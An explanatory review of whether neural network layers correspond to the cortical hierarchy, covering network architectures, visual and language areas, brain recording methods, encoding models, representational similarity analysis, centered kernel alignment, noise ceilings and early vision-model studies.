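# Do brain-alignment results show that neural networks and the brain share a representational hierarchy?

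## What are a model's layers, the cortex's hierarchy and the claim that they match?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word, through a series of adjustable numerical steps. For more than a decade, neuroscientists have compared the numbers inside these networks with recordings from brains given the same input. The network's activity often predicts the brain's activity. In many studies, the network's early steps best match the parts of the cortex that sensory signals reach first, while later steps match areas further along. A common interpretation is that networks and brains build up their representations through the same stages. Whether the evidence supports this depends partly on what counts as a stage, which differs between image networks, language models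 and the cortex.

### Layers and activations

A network consists of units grouped into layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the activity in the layer below, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. A layer therefore computes h = φ(Wx + b), where h is the layer's activations, x is the activations of the layer below, W and b are the weights and constants that training adjusts, and φ is the nonlinear function. Without the nonlinear function, a single layer could compute anything that a stack of layers could. The pattern of activations that a stimulus evokes across a layer is the layer's representation of that stimulus. Neuroscientists use the same word for the pattern of activity that a stimulus evokes in a brain area.

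Many vision studies have used convolutional networks. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, traces their design to Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from the cat. Hubel and Wiesel found "simple" cells that responded to a bar with a particular tilt at a particular place, and "complex" cells that responded to the same tilt at several nearby places. A convolutional layer imitates the simple cells by sliding a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computing a response at each position, which gives one "feature map" per filter. A pooling step imitates the complex cells by keeping only the largest response in each small patch of the map. Engineers repeat these operations several times and end with a layer that has one unit for each category. AlexNet, the eight-layer network that made the method famous in 2012, learned to sort photographs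 into a thousand categories.

Because pooling merges neighboring positions, units in deeper layers respond to larger portions of the image and to more complicated shapes. Neurons in later visual areas do the same, so researchers often treat each stack of convolution and pooling as a stand-in for one area. Lindsay points out that the designers built in this resemblance deliberately. Evidence that the network works like the visual system therefore has to come from resemblances that were not part of the design.

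Most current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents the architecture as a running total. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer adds to that vector twice. First, an attention block adds information from other tokens, usually the preceding ones, in proportions that the model computes afresh each time. Then a feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately and adds the result. The vector after layer n is x(n) = x(n−1) + attention(n) + feedforward(n). Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a linear step and a normalization turn it into a probability for every possible next token.

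*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a typical case. It compares a multilingual version of the language model BERT with brain recordings from people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. The model has 12 layers, so it produces 13 successive representations of each word, counting the one that enters the first layer. Each representation is a vector of 768 numbers.

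Each transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the vector at layer 10 usually still contains much of what it contained at layer 2, although a later layer can in principle cancel what an earlier one added. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the residual stream as preserving information and refining it with depth. If one transformer layer predicts a brain area well, its neighbors probably will too, and the choice of a single best layer may rest on small differences. Many newer convolutional networks also have connections that skip layers, so the problem is not confined to language models.

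### The visual, auditory and language areas

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, which anatomists divide into areas. In monkeys and humans, signals from the retina pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head. From there, the ventral stream runs through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* describes this stream as analyzing texture and shape. A largely separate dorsal stream processes spatial layout.

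On the textbook account, V1 extracts simple features such as orientation and contrast, V4 responds to moderately complex features such as curvature, and IT represents faces, bodies and objects. However, *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* describes evidence that V4 and IT still represent color, luminance and contrast. Like a transformer, the ventral stream may carry early information forward while adding new features.

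Sound signals pass through several stations below the cortex, including the cochlear nucleus and the inferior colliculus, before reaching the auditory cortex. In humans the primary auditory cortex lies in Heschl's gyrus, a fold on the upper surface of the temporal lobe. Next to it is the superior temporal gyrus, a higher auditory region critical for speech. Understanding words and sentences engages a wider set of areas, including the middle temporal gyrus, the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus in the parietal lobe. Yang and colleagues also found responses to whole stories in regions near the midline, such as the posterior cingulate and medial prefrontal cortex, that contribute to memory and keeping track of context. The order of these areas is harder to establish than that of V1, V2, V4 and IT, partly because the detailed wiring studies of vision come from monkeys, and no other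 animal has human language.

### What each recording method measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the balance of oxygenated and deoxygenated blood, which shifts when nearby neurons become active. It covers the whole brain, and Williams and Henson (2018), in *Recent advances in functional neuroimaging analysis for cognitive neuroscience*, put its precision at a few millimeters in space and about a second in time. The blood response lags the neural activity by several seconds. Yang and colleagues had one brain image every two seconds, so several spoken words could fall within a single image.

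Magnetoencephalography (MEG) has the opposite strengths. Sensors outside the head detect the magnetic fields produced by electrical currents in large groups of neurons. They track activity millisecond by millisecond, but they locate its source only to within a few centimeters, and never with certainty. A region that size can contain several visual areas.

Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes that surgeons place directly on the cortex of patients with severe epilepsy to find where seizures begin. It combines fine timing with fairly fine location, but only where the patient's treatment calls for electrodes. McCarty, Woolnough and colleagues (2022), in *The Listening Zone of Human Electrocorticographic Field Potential Recordings*, used recordings from 71 patients to estimate how far away an electrode picks up activity. For fast activity, between 70 and 150 cycles per second, the zone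 of a surface electrode was about 6.6 millimeters wide, and slower activity spread further. According to *Illusions of Visual Motion Elicited by Electrical Stimulation of Human MT Complex*, each electrode pools the activity of roughly 500,000 neurons, about as many as a small fMRI voxel (the smallest volume that a scan distinguishes).

Only microelectrodes inside the tissue pick up the firing of individual neurons, and they sample very few. *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex* reports recordings from 685 neurons at nine sites in the superior temporal gyrus, made while people listened to sentences. One speech feature dominated at each site, but a substantial share of the neurons encoded other features. The neurons' pooled activity also predicted the ECoG signal at the surface. A model that predicts an fMRI voxel or an ECoG electrode has therefore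 matched an average over many neurons with different preferences.

### What "cortical hierarchy" means

Neuroscientists use "hierarchy" for several orderings of the cortex that do not always match. The best known is based on wiring. The cortex has six layers of cells, which are unrelated to a network's layers. Connections between areas count as feedforward if they start mainly in the upper layers and end in layer 4, and as feedback if they start mainly in the deep layers and end outside layer 4.

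Felleman and Van Essen applied this rule to the macaque monkey in *Distributed Hierarchical Processing in the Primate Cerebral Cortex* (1991). They gathered reports of 305 connections, 31% of those possible, among 32 visual and visual-association areas, and arranged the areas so that feedforward connections pointed up and feedback connections pointed down. The resulting diagram has ten cortical levels, with V1 at the bottom. About a tenth of the connections and relationships did not fit cleanly. Felleman and Van Essen thought the strongest genuine exception was the link between areas MSTd and 7a, which other anatomists had reported as feedback in one direction and sideways in the other.

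Hilgetag and Goulas (2020) argue in *‘Hierarchy’ in the organization of brain networks* that the levels of this diagram do not count steps from the eye, although many people read it as a flowchart of visual processing. Counting the fewest connections between the retina and each area produces a different and much flatter order. The data also do not determine a single diagram. *Anatomy of hierarchy* reports 150,000 equally plausible solutions, and Hilgetag and Goulas note that only V1 and V2 keep the same position in all the best arrangements.

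Physiologists can instead order areas by how their neurons behave. One measure is the size of a neuron's receptive field, the part of the visual field to which it responds, which grows roughly in line with anatomical level. Another is response latency, the delay before a neuron first reacts to a stimulus, which agrees poorly with the wiring diagram. *Combining Structural Connectivity and Response Latencies* shows from earlier recordings that latencies in the macaque frontal eye field, at level 9 of the original diagram, overlap considerably with those in V1. By contrast, Hilgetag and Goulas describe simulations in which the flatter order reproduced the measured latencies almost perfectly.

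Cortical areas can also be ordered by their time windows, meaning how far back in time input still influences their present response. Following a story requires linking events across sentences, which engages association areas far from the sensory cortex. Hilgetag and Goulas connect these time windows to anatomy. In one computational model, areas had different time windows because they differed in the density of dendritic spines, the small protrusions where neurons receive input.

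Spine density is also one of many properties that change gradually and together across the cortex, from the primary sensory areas to the "transmodal" association cortex, which is not tied to any one sense. Hilgetag and Goulas treat the levels of the wiring diagram as a by-product of this gradient.

Most of the pathways in the macaque data run in both directions, so the cortex is not a one-way pipeline in any of these orderings. V1 also sends signals to several areas in parallel, and *A massively asynchronous, parallel brain* describes routes from the thalamus that bypass V1. Felleman later criticized the flowchart reading. In *Reappraising the functional implications* (2007), Hegdé and Felleman concluded that visual processing "neither is hierarchical nor parallels the anatomical hierarchy". According to *What is Bottom-Up and What is Top-Down in Predictive Coding?*, they also held that the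 anatomical order is clear-cut only up to V4 and the motion area MT. Hilgetag and Goulas reply that much of this disappointment comes from expecting the wiring diagram to describe processing steps, which it never did. These doubts most weaken the case for a precise sequence of ten levels. A coarse order from V1 through V4 to IT is easier to defend, and most comparisons with vision models rely on it.

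The primate arrangement may not hold for other mammals. Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2019), in *Comparison Against Task Driven Artificial Neural Networks Reveals Functional Organization*, compared six mouse visual areas with the layers of an image network. V1 matched an earlier layer than the other five areas, but those five showed no clear order among themselves. Lanfranchi, Wekselblatt and colleagues (2025), in *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew*, also question whether the primate arrangement is universal.

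Language research has a related problem, since studies test for "hierarchy" in different ways. Yang and colleagues describe some that compare a model's input vectors with one deeper layer, some that find the best-matching layer for each region, and some that relate that layer to the region's distance from sensory cortex. Two studies can therefore both report a hierarchy, or disagree about one, without having measured the same thing.

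### Four claims of increasing strength

The statement that networks and brains share a hierarchy can mean any of four things. The sections that follow test them in turn.

1. The activity of some layer predicts the activity of a brain area.
2. The layers that match best get deeper as one moves to later brain areas or later moments in time. This is an ordered correspondence.
3. A layer and the area it matches represent the same things.
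4. The model and the brain reach their representations through the same sequence of transformations. This is shared computation.

To test whether a layer predicts a brain area's activity, researchers usually fit an encoding model, a regression from the layer's activations to the recorded activity, and check it on stimuli not used in the fit. Accurate predictions show that the layer contains information related to the area's responses, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, stress that this is a substantial result, since neurons and deep units are both highly nonlinear functions of the stimulus and would rarely match by accident. But it doesn't show whether layers and areas follow the same order, and the brain need not use everything that an analyst can find in its activity. Williams and Henson make the latter point about the related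 practice of decoding stimuli from brain recordings.

An ordered correspondence also requires the best-matching layer to get deeper along the cortex. Researchers test this by finding the layer that best matches each area. Yamins and Nayebi describe such an order for V1, V4 and the posterior and anterior parts of IT, though they call the pattern "not totally universal". Some studies also find an order in time. In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026), shallow layers of the image model DINOv3 best predicted early visual areas in fMRI, and deeper layers best predicted association cortex. In MEG, all the layers reached about the same peak correlation, 0.079, but the shallow ones reached it earlier. The error signals that pass backward through the network to adjust its weights showed no such order, so the result does not arise merely because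 a network has numbered layers.

Yamins and Nayebi argue that the order rules out the explanation that networks simply have enough features to fit anything. That seems right as far as it goes, but four areas can fall into only 24 orders, so assigning distinct layers at random would get the order right about once in 24 attempts. Any single property that grows along both sequences could also produce the match, even if the two systems had little else in common. Shi and colleagues noticed a possible example when they enlarged their network's input images. The mouse areas' preferred layers moved deeper, which suggested to them that preferred depth might partly track receptive-field size.

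A one-way regression cannot establish that matched stages represent the same things, because a layer may predict an area well while also containing a great deal that the area lacks. One alternative is representational similarity analysis, which tests whether the two systems treat the same pairs of stimuli as alike. Yamins and Nayebi distinguish two degrees of sameness between networks. Under weak alignment, a linear map plus a constant converts one network's activity into the other's for every input, without losing any distinctions. Under strong alignment, each unit has a counterpart in the other network, up to a rescaling. In practice, comparisons with brains only approximate either kind of alignment.

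Two systems share a computation if they use the same operations to get from one representation to the next. They could pass through similar representations without doing so. A standard convolutional network runs once from input to output, and Lindsay notes that researchers take it to model only the very first phase of vision, before feedback and loops within areas take effect. A transformer reading a story has direct access to the stored vectors of every earlier word in its window, while a human listener hears each word once and has to remember it. Yang and colleagues argue that a good prediction establishes that a model's representation varies with brain activity, but leaves open whether the model and the brain computed it the same way. Yamins and Nayebi are more optimistic because they think hard tasks have few distinct solutions, but they too grant that it is "not obvious" how far correlations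 justify inferring a shared computation.

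## How is a model layer matched to a brain area?

To match a model layer to a brain area, researchers compare a table of the layer's activations with a table of brain recordings. The same row in both tables belongs to the same stimulus or the same moment in a story. Most researchers fit an encoding model, which predicts the brain table from the model table. Others use representational similarity analysis or centered kernel alignment, which compare how the rows within each table relate to one another. Each method yields one score per layer and area, and the evidence for a shared hierarchy comes from how those scores change with depth.

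### Preparing the data

In a typical vision study, *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) used fMRI recordings from 10 people who had watched more than a thousand three-second video clips. They ran the same clips through 47 vision models and extracted activations from up to 15 layers of each.

A single layer of an image network can have hundreds of thousands of units, far more than there are stimuli, so researchers usually shrink it before matching it to a brain area. Höfling and colleagues multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which left 5,919 numbers per clip and roughly preserved the distances between clips. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) instead used a form of principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of units that vary most across images.

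Researchers also have to decide whether and how to combine a model's vectors. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues added up the vectors for all the tokens in a sentence when they had one brain scan per sentence. These decisions affect the scores. Baghel and colleagues found that transformers predicted brain activity less well when each image's patches were pooled into one vector than when the patches were kept separate.

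fMRI recordings need a further step because the blood response they measure is slow. One method assumes a standard shape for this response, called the hemodynamic response function, and spreads each word's or image's features over time to match. The other makes several delayed copies of every feature and fits a separate regression weight to each copy. Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025) teach the second method in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*. With delays of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds, the features at 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 seconds together predict the response at 30 seconds.

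Delayed copies let the blood response have a different shape in every voxel, but they multiply the number of weights. Five copies of a 768-number word vector make 3,840 features. Some studies use fewer copies. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) uses three, delayed by 3.2, 4.8 and 6.4 seconds, around the time the response usually peaks. Yang and colleagues tried both methods on the last layer of multilingual BERT and got similar brain maps, with slightly lower scores from the delayed copies.

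Electrical and magnetic recordings have no such lag, so researchers can fit a separate regression at each moment after the stimulus. Baghel and colleagues used electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp, and divided the second around each image into 10-millisecond steps.

### Fitting and scoring an encoding model

Let y hold one voxel's responses at n moments, and let X hold the layer's p features at the same moments. A linear encoding model assumes y ≈ Xb, where b is a list of weights. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that make the squared error smallest. If there are more features than moments, infinitely many sets of weights do this equally well, and most of them predict new data badly. Ridge regression solves the problem by penalizing large weights. It minimizes

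‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖²,

and the solution is b = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers try a range of values for λ and keep the one that best predicts a portion of the training data that they set aside. Yang and colleagues tried ten values between 10⁻³ and 10⁸ and chose separately for each brain region.

The penalty makes ridge regression sensitive to the scale of the features. A unit whose activity varies widely needs only a small weight to have a large effect, so the regression relies on it more readily. Yang and colleagues gave all features the same variance before fitting. *Topographic Constraints Shape Brain-Like Component Structure in Auditory Models* (2025) keeps the original scale so that more variable units have more influence. Two laboratories could therefore get different scores for the same layer.

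Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022) explain in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* why the regression is usually linear. A flexible nonlinear regression could identify the objects in an image from its raw pixels, so even pixels would appear to represent objects. A linear regression avoids this because it can only take weighted sums of its inputs.

Researchers then test the fitted model on data they did not use to fit it. Recordings made close together in time resemble each other regardless of the stimulus, so careful studies hold out long continuous stretches. Yang and colleagues held out one of nine scanning runs at a time, and *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) holds out six or seven whole stories.

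There are two common scores. One is the Pearson correlation between the recorded responses y and the predictions ŷ:

r = Σ(yₜ − ȳ)(ŷₜ − m) / √[Σ(yₜ − ȳ)² · Σ(ŷₜ − m)²],

where ȳ and m are the averages of y and ŷ. The other is the out-of-sample R², which compares the model's squared error with the error from always guessing the average of the training data:

R² = 1 − Σ(yₜ − ŷₜ)² / Σ(yₜ − ȳ_train)².

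Unlike the correlation, R² depends on the size of the predictions. Suppose the true responses are −1, 0 and 1, the training average is 0, and the model predicts −2, 0 and 2. The correlation is 1, but R² is 0, because the model's errors are as large as those from guessing the average every time. R² is negative if the model does worse than that. Feghhi and colleagues prefer R² because it can be read as a fraction of variance, which makes it easier to calculate how much one set of features adds to another.

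Raw scores can be tiny. In Yang and colleagues' study, the highest average correlation for any large cortical network was about 0.038, which corresponds to roughly 0.14% of the variance. Such a score means little without an estimate of how much of the signal any model could have predicted.

### The noise ceiling

Experimenters estimate that limit by presenting some stimuli repeatedly. The part of the response that recurs every time is signal, and the rest is noise. An encoding model makes the same prediction for every repetition, so it can explain only the signal. If the signal has variance S and the noise on a single presentation has variance N, the highest possible R² for an average over m presentations is S / (S + N/m). When the noise variance is four times the signal variance, this ceiling is 0.20 for one presentation, 0.43 for three and 0.71 for ten. Participants in the dataset that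 Höfling and colleagues used saw each training clip three times and each test clip ten times, so the test data were much less noisy.

Researchers often divide the raw score by the ceiling and report the result as a share of the explainable variance. *Topographic Constraints Shape Brain-Like Component Structure in Auditory Models* also corrects for noise in the predictions, which arises because the weights are fit to noisy training data. The standard correction for both sources of noise divides the squared correlation by the product of the reliabilities of the measured and predicted responses.

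A voxel's ceiling is the same for every layer, so dividing by it can't change which layer scores highest for that voxel, but it can change how one area compares with another. It also magnifies errors where the ceiling is low. Dividing a raw R² of 0.02 by a ceiling of 0.05 gives 0.40, but it also multiplies the uncertainty by twenty. Höfling and colleagues doubt that the extra differences between models that appear after normalization mean much when so much variance remains unexplained.

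Studies need to estimate a chance level for their scores as well as a ceiling. Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to shuffle the predictions in time, score them again, and repeat this many times. With enough data, even a very small score will be statistically significant, so they recommend reporting the effect size alongside its significance.

### Representational similarity analysis

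An encoding model has to learn how units relate to voxels. Representational similarity analysis doesn't, because it compares pairs of stimuli within each system. According to *Representational geometry*, this also makes it easy to compare different people or species, whose voxels or neurons have no natural one-to-one match.

The researcher first measures how different the patterns evoked by each pair of stimuli i and j are, usually as Dᵢⱼ = 1 − corr(xᵢ, xⱼ), where xᵢ is the pattern for stimulus i. A dissimilarity of 0 means the two patterns are perfectly correlated, and 2 means they are perfectly anticorrelated. The values for the model layer form one representational dissimilarity matrix, and those for the brain area form another. The score is the correlation between the two matrices, counting each pair of stimuli once.

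Here is an invented example with four stimuli, three voxels and three model units.

| Stimulus | Brain area | Model layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Dog | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 3, 2 |
| Cup | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Bowl | 1, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 1 |

To compare cat and dog in the brain area, we subtract each pattern's average of 2, which leaves (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1). Their correlation is 0.5, so their dissimilarity is also 0.5. The other pairs work the same way.

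| Pair | Brain area | Model layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cat and cup | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Cat and bowl | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Dog and cup | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Dog and bowl | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Cup and bowl | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The correlation between the two columns of dissimilarities is 0.59. The columns differ only for the dog and the cup, which have opposite patterns in the brain area and similar ones in the layer. If the layer's response to the cup were 3, 1, 2, the columns would be identical and the correlation would be 1, even though the first voxel responds more to the animals and the first unit responds more to the crockery. A layer can therefore match a brain area perfectly on this measure without its individual units matching individual voxels.

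Real studies have many more pairs, such as the 5,151 from the 102 test clips in Höfling and colleagues' dataset. Researchers also use different correlations for the final step. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* recommends Kendall's tau-a, a rank-based correlation, when a model predicts many ties, as when all animals are equally similar in the model.

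The standard version of this analysis fits no weights, so every unit counts in proportion to how much it varies. Units unrelated to the brain area therefore lower the score, whereas ridge regression could give them weights near zero. As a result, the two methods can match different layers to the same area.

The noise ceiling for this analysis is usually estimated from other participants' data. In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, the ceiling is the average correlation between each participant's matrix and the mean matrix of the other participants. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* treats such an estimate as a lower bound. The upper bound comes from the matrix that best fits all the participants, including the one being tested. Even a perfect model of the group should score between the two bounds, because people differ and each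 person's recordings are noisy.

### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares similarities between stimuli, but it uses dot products instead of correlations. Let X hold the model's activations and Y the brain's responses, with one row per stimulus and each column shifted to average zero. The linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every unit and every voxel. It also equals the overlap between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the tables of dot products between every pair of stimuli, so CKA is the cosine of the angle between those two tables. It runs from 0 to 1.

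*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA for comparing networks with each other. Rotating a representation or scaling all of it by the same amount does not change the score, but stretching it in one direction does. Kornblith and colleagues wanted the score to reflect stretching because networks that start from different random weights develop similar patterns along their largest directions of variation. In their tests, CKA could match corresponding layers of such networks when earlier measures could not. They also proved that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear change gives the same score to every layer that has at least as many independent units as there are stimuli.

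CKA has a flaw of its own when units greatly outnumber stimuli. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite an approximation for the score that two tables of pure noise receive. With N stimuli and tables of P₁ and P₂ columns, it simplifies to

√[P₁P₂ / ((P₁ + N + 1)(P₂ + N + 1))].

With 1,000 stimuli and an area of 500 voxels, a layer of 1,000 random units scores about 0.41, and a layer of 100,000 random units scores about 0.57. The layers of a convolutional network often differ in size by this much, so a layer could "best match" an area only because it is the widest.

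Murphy and colleagues found this bias in real recordings. Across the layers of two image networks, the standard CKA score for V1 in fMRI and for MEG sensors at the back of the head rose with depth, even after they shuffled the brain data so that responses no longer matched their images. A corrected version of CKA was about zero for the shuffled data. For the unshuffled data, it showed a small positive match in fMRI and none in MEG. Studies that use CKA to find preferred layers should therefore use the corrected version and report the score for shuffled data.

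### Separating overlapping features

Suppose a deep language layer predicts an area well. The layer may do so only because it still contains information about individual words that a much simpler model would also supply. Variance partitioning estimates how much two feature sets, A and B, contribute separately and together. The researcher fits one model with A, one with B and one with both. Then

- variance unique to A = R²(A and B) − R²(B);
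- variance unique to B = R²(A and B) − R²(A);
- shared variance = R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A and B).

If A alone explains 10%, B alone 8% and both together 12%, then 4% is unique to A, 2% is unique to B, and 6% is shared. The shared part cannot be credited to either set. The joint model can overfit and do worse on held-out data than a smaller model, which makes a unique share negative. Feghhi and colleagues handle this by taking the best score among the joint model and all the smaller models inside it. The number of models roughly doubles with each added set, since m sets require 2ᵐ − 1 fits. Partitioning the 12 layers of BERT this way would take 4,095 models per brain region and produce as many numbers to interpret.

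Joint models also need a more flexible penalty. Ridge regression applies the same λ to every feature, and Feghhi and colleagues note that this can put small feature sets at a disadvantage. One of theirs is a four-number code for a sentence's position in a passage, which has to compete with a layer of 1,600 numbers. Banded ridge regression gives each feature set its own penalty by minimizing

‖y − Σᵢ Xᵢbᵢ‖² + Σᵢ λᵢ‖bᵢ‖².

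If a set of features predicts nothing useful, or repeats what another set already provides, its λ tends to become very large and the set contributes almost nothing to the predictions. Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe an example from earlier work in their laboratory on people watching films. Labels for the objects and actions on screen predicted activity in early visual areas, but certain objects tend to come with certain kinds of movement. When a banded model also included low-level motion features, the labels no longer contributed to its predictions in those areas. Without the motion features, the result might have suggested that early visual areas represent meaning.

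When this method compares neighboring layers whose features are nearly identical, the data cannot determine how to divide the credit between them. According to Dupré la Tour and colleagues, the split may then depend on details such as the starting values of the fitting procedure.

### Reading a hierarchy from the scores

Once each area has a preferred layer, the one with the highest score, researchers usually test whether layers and areas follow the same order by computing the rank correlation between the layer's number and the area's position along the cortex. Höfling and colleagues cite the brain hierarchy score, a summary measure for whole networks that Nonaka and colleagues proposed in 2021. Some studies compute the correlation over thousands of voxels instead of a few areas. This can make the result look far more certain than it is, because neighboring voxels respond similarly and are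 not independent evidence.

For recordings with fine timing, researchers compute each layer's score at every delay after the stimulus or word, find the delay at which the score peaks, and correlate that delay with the layer's depth. A high correlation shows that deeper layers tend to peak later, but not how much later. If four successive layers peak at 200, 201, 202 and 203 milliseconds, the correlation is 1. Studies should also report how many milliseconds separate the layers' peaks, and compare this with the time resolution of the analysis.

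Preferred layers have the same weakness. An example with invented numbers has two brain areas and a four-layer network, with a standard error of 0.02 on every score.

| Layer | Early area | Late area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

The best-matching layer is layer 2 for the early area and layer 3 for the late area, which is the expected order. But in each area, the best layer scores only one standard error above the worst and half a standard error above its neighbors. If the true curves were flat and the errors were independent, each area's best layer would be a random choice among the four. The late area's best layer would then be deeper than the early area's in 6 of the 16 possible combinations (37.5%), and at least as deep in 10.

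In real data, preferred layers are often this fragile. Dupré la Tour and colleagues saw the problem when they used seven layers of AlexNet to predict the responses of a person watching short film clips. In an earlier workshop paper, *A finer mapping of convolutional neural network layers to the visual cortex*, members of the same laboratory had called the method "non-robust". They recommend fitting all the layers together and averaging the layer numbers, weighting each layer by its share of the explained variance, which gave a smoother progression across the visual cortex. Ordinary ridge regression pulled the averages toward the middle layers because it spread its weight over all the layers. Banded ridge regression reduced that bias.

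Studies that report preferred layers should also show the score of every layer in every area, with its uncertainty. Readers can then see when two areas have different preferred layers but nearly identical score curves. The full curves also show patterns that a single best layer hides. In Baghel and colleagues' EEG comparison, convolutional networks and transformers predicted brain activity about equally well in their early and middle layers, and the convolutional networks fell behind only in the deeper ones.

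The curves alone cannot show whether two layers differ, because every layer is scored on the same participants, with the same noise. The 0.01 gap in the example would be convincing if nearly every participant showed it, even though the error bars overlap. Researchers therefore need to test the differences within participants. Yang and colleagues did this for every pair of layers by randomly reversing the sign of each participant's difference many times to see how large an average difference chance would produce. They found no difference between most pairs of layers in most regions. An ordered correspondence also needs a crossover, in which the shallower layer predicts the early area better and the deeper layer predicts the late area better. To establish this, researchers have to test whether the gap between the layers changes from one area to the other, because testing each area separately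 is not enough. In the example, the gap changes by 0.02, which is no larger than the standard error of a single score.

Researchers can also check a preferred layer with a bootstrap, in which they draw new groups of participants at random from the original group, find the preferred layer again in each, and report how often it stays the same. Yang and colleagues drew 5,000 groups for each language. The preferred layers matched the original ones 92.1% of the time in English, 91.3% in French and 88.5% in Mandarin. But the regions with the most stable preferences in one language were not the most stable in another, and the correlations between languages were close to zero. A preferred layer can therefore be repeatable in one group of listeners without being part of a general order.

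## Do vision models share the hierarchy of the visual cortex?

The claim that vision models share the hierarchy of the visual cortex goes back to a few studies from 2014 to 2016, which compared convolutional networks with monkey and human visual areas and found that later areas matched later layers. Other laboratories have since found the same order with new images, recordings and networks. But when one group fed brain activity into a network, every visual area matched the late layers best. Another group trained networks directly on brain activity and got accurate predictions from a model without this order.

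### The founding studies

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 while two macaques looked at 5,760 images. Each image showed a realistic computer-rendered object, such as a chair or a face, in front of an unrelated natural scene. The objects varied in position, size and pose, which makes recognition hard. A linear classifier could sort the objects about as well from V4 activity as from IT activity when this variation was low, but it did much worse from V4 when the variation was high.

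Yamins and colleagues looked for a network that was good at recognizing objects, rather than training one to match the neurons. They tested thousands of small networks, and those that categorized objects better also predicted IT better, with a correlation of 0.78 among the networks optimized for categorization. They then built a larger, four-layer network on the same principle, using different objects from those the monkeys saw, and fitted a linear encoding model from each layer to each recording site. Predictions of IT improved with every layer, and the top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The third layer predicted V4 best, explaining 51.7%.

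An ordered correspondence requires this crossover, although the right order is not very surprising with only two areas. Yamins and colleagues also tested whether the match arose merely because IT and the network both sort objects into categories. A hypothetical model given the correct category of every object predicted IT less well than the network did and explained almost none of the variance in V4.

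In *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, also from 2014, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte reached a similar conclusion with representational similarity analysis. They compared 37 model representations of 96 pictures of isolated objects with fMRI from human IT and cell recordings from monkey IT. The models included hand-designed image features, earlier models of the ventral stream and the layers of AlexNet. Only AlexNet had learned from a large set of labeled photographs, and its match with human IT rose from layer to layer. Its last two layers came close to the noise ceiling.

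AlexNet's layers also grouped the pictures by category less strongly than IT did. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte reached the ceiling by training three classifiers on the last layer's features to separate animate from inanimate things, faces from other things, and bodies from other things. A weighted combination of these classifiers and all the layers matched human IT even better. The network's higher layers therefore resembled IT more than its lower layers did, but no layer was equivalent to IT.

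In *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, Güçlü and van Gerven (2014) found evidence for a gradient across several human visual areas. They compared fMRI recordings of one person viewing 1,870 grayscale photographs with an eight-layer convolutional network trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories. For each of 25,915 voxels, they fitted a ridge regression from every layer and assigned the voxel to the layer with the smallest cross-validated error. They kept the 13% of voxels that the regressions predicted better than chance. The average assigned layer was 1.8 in V1, 2.3 in V2, 3.0 in V4 and 4.9 in the lateral occipital complex (LOC), a region that responds to objects.

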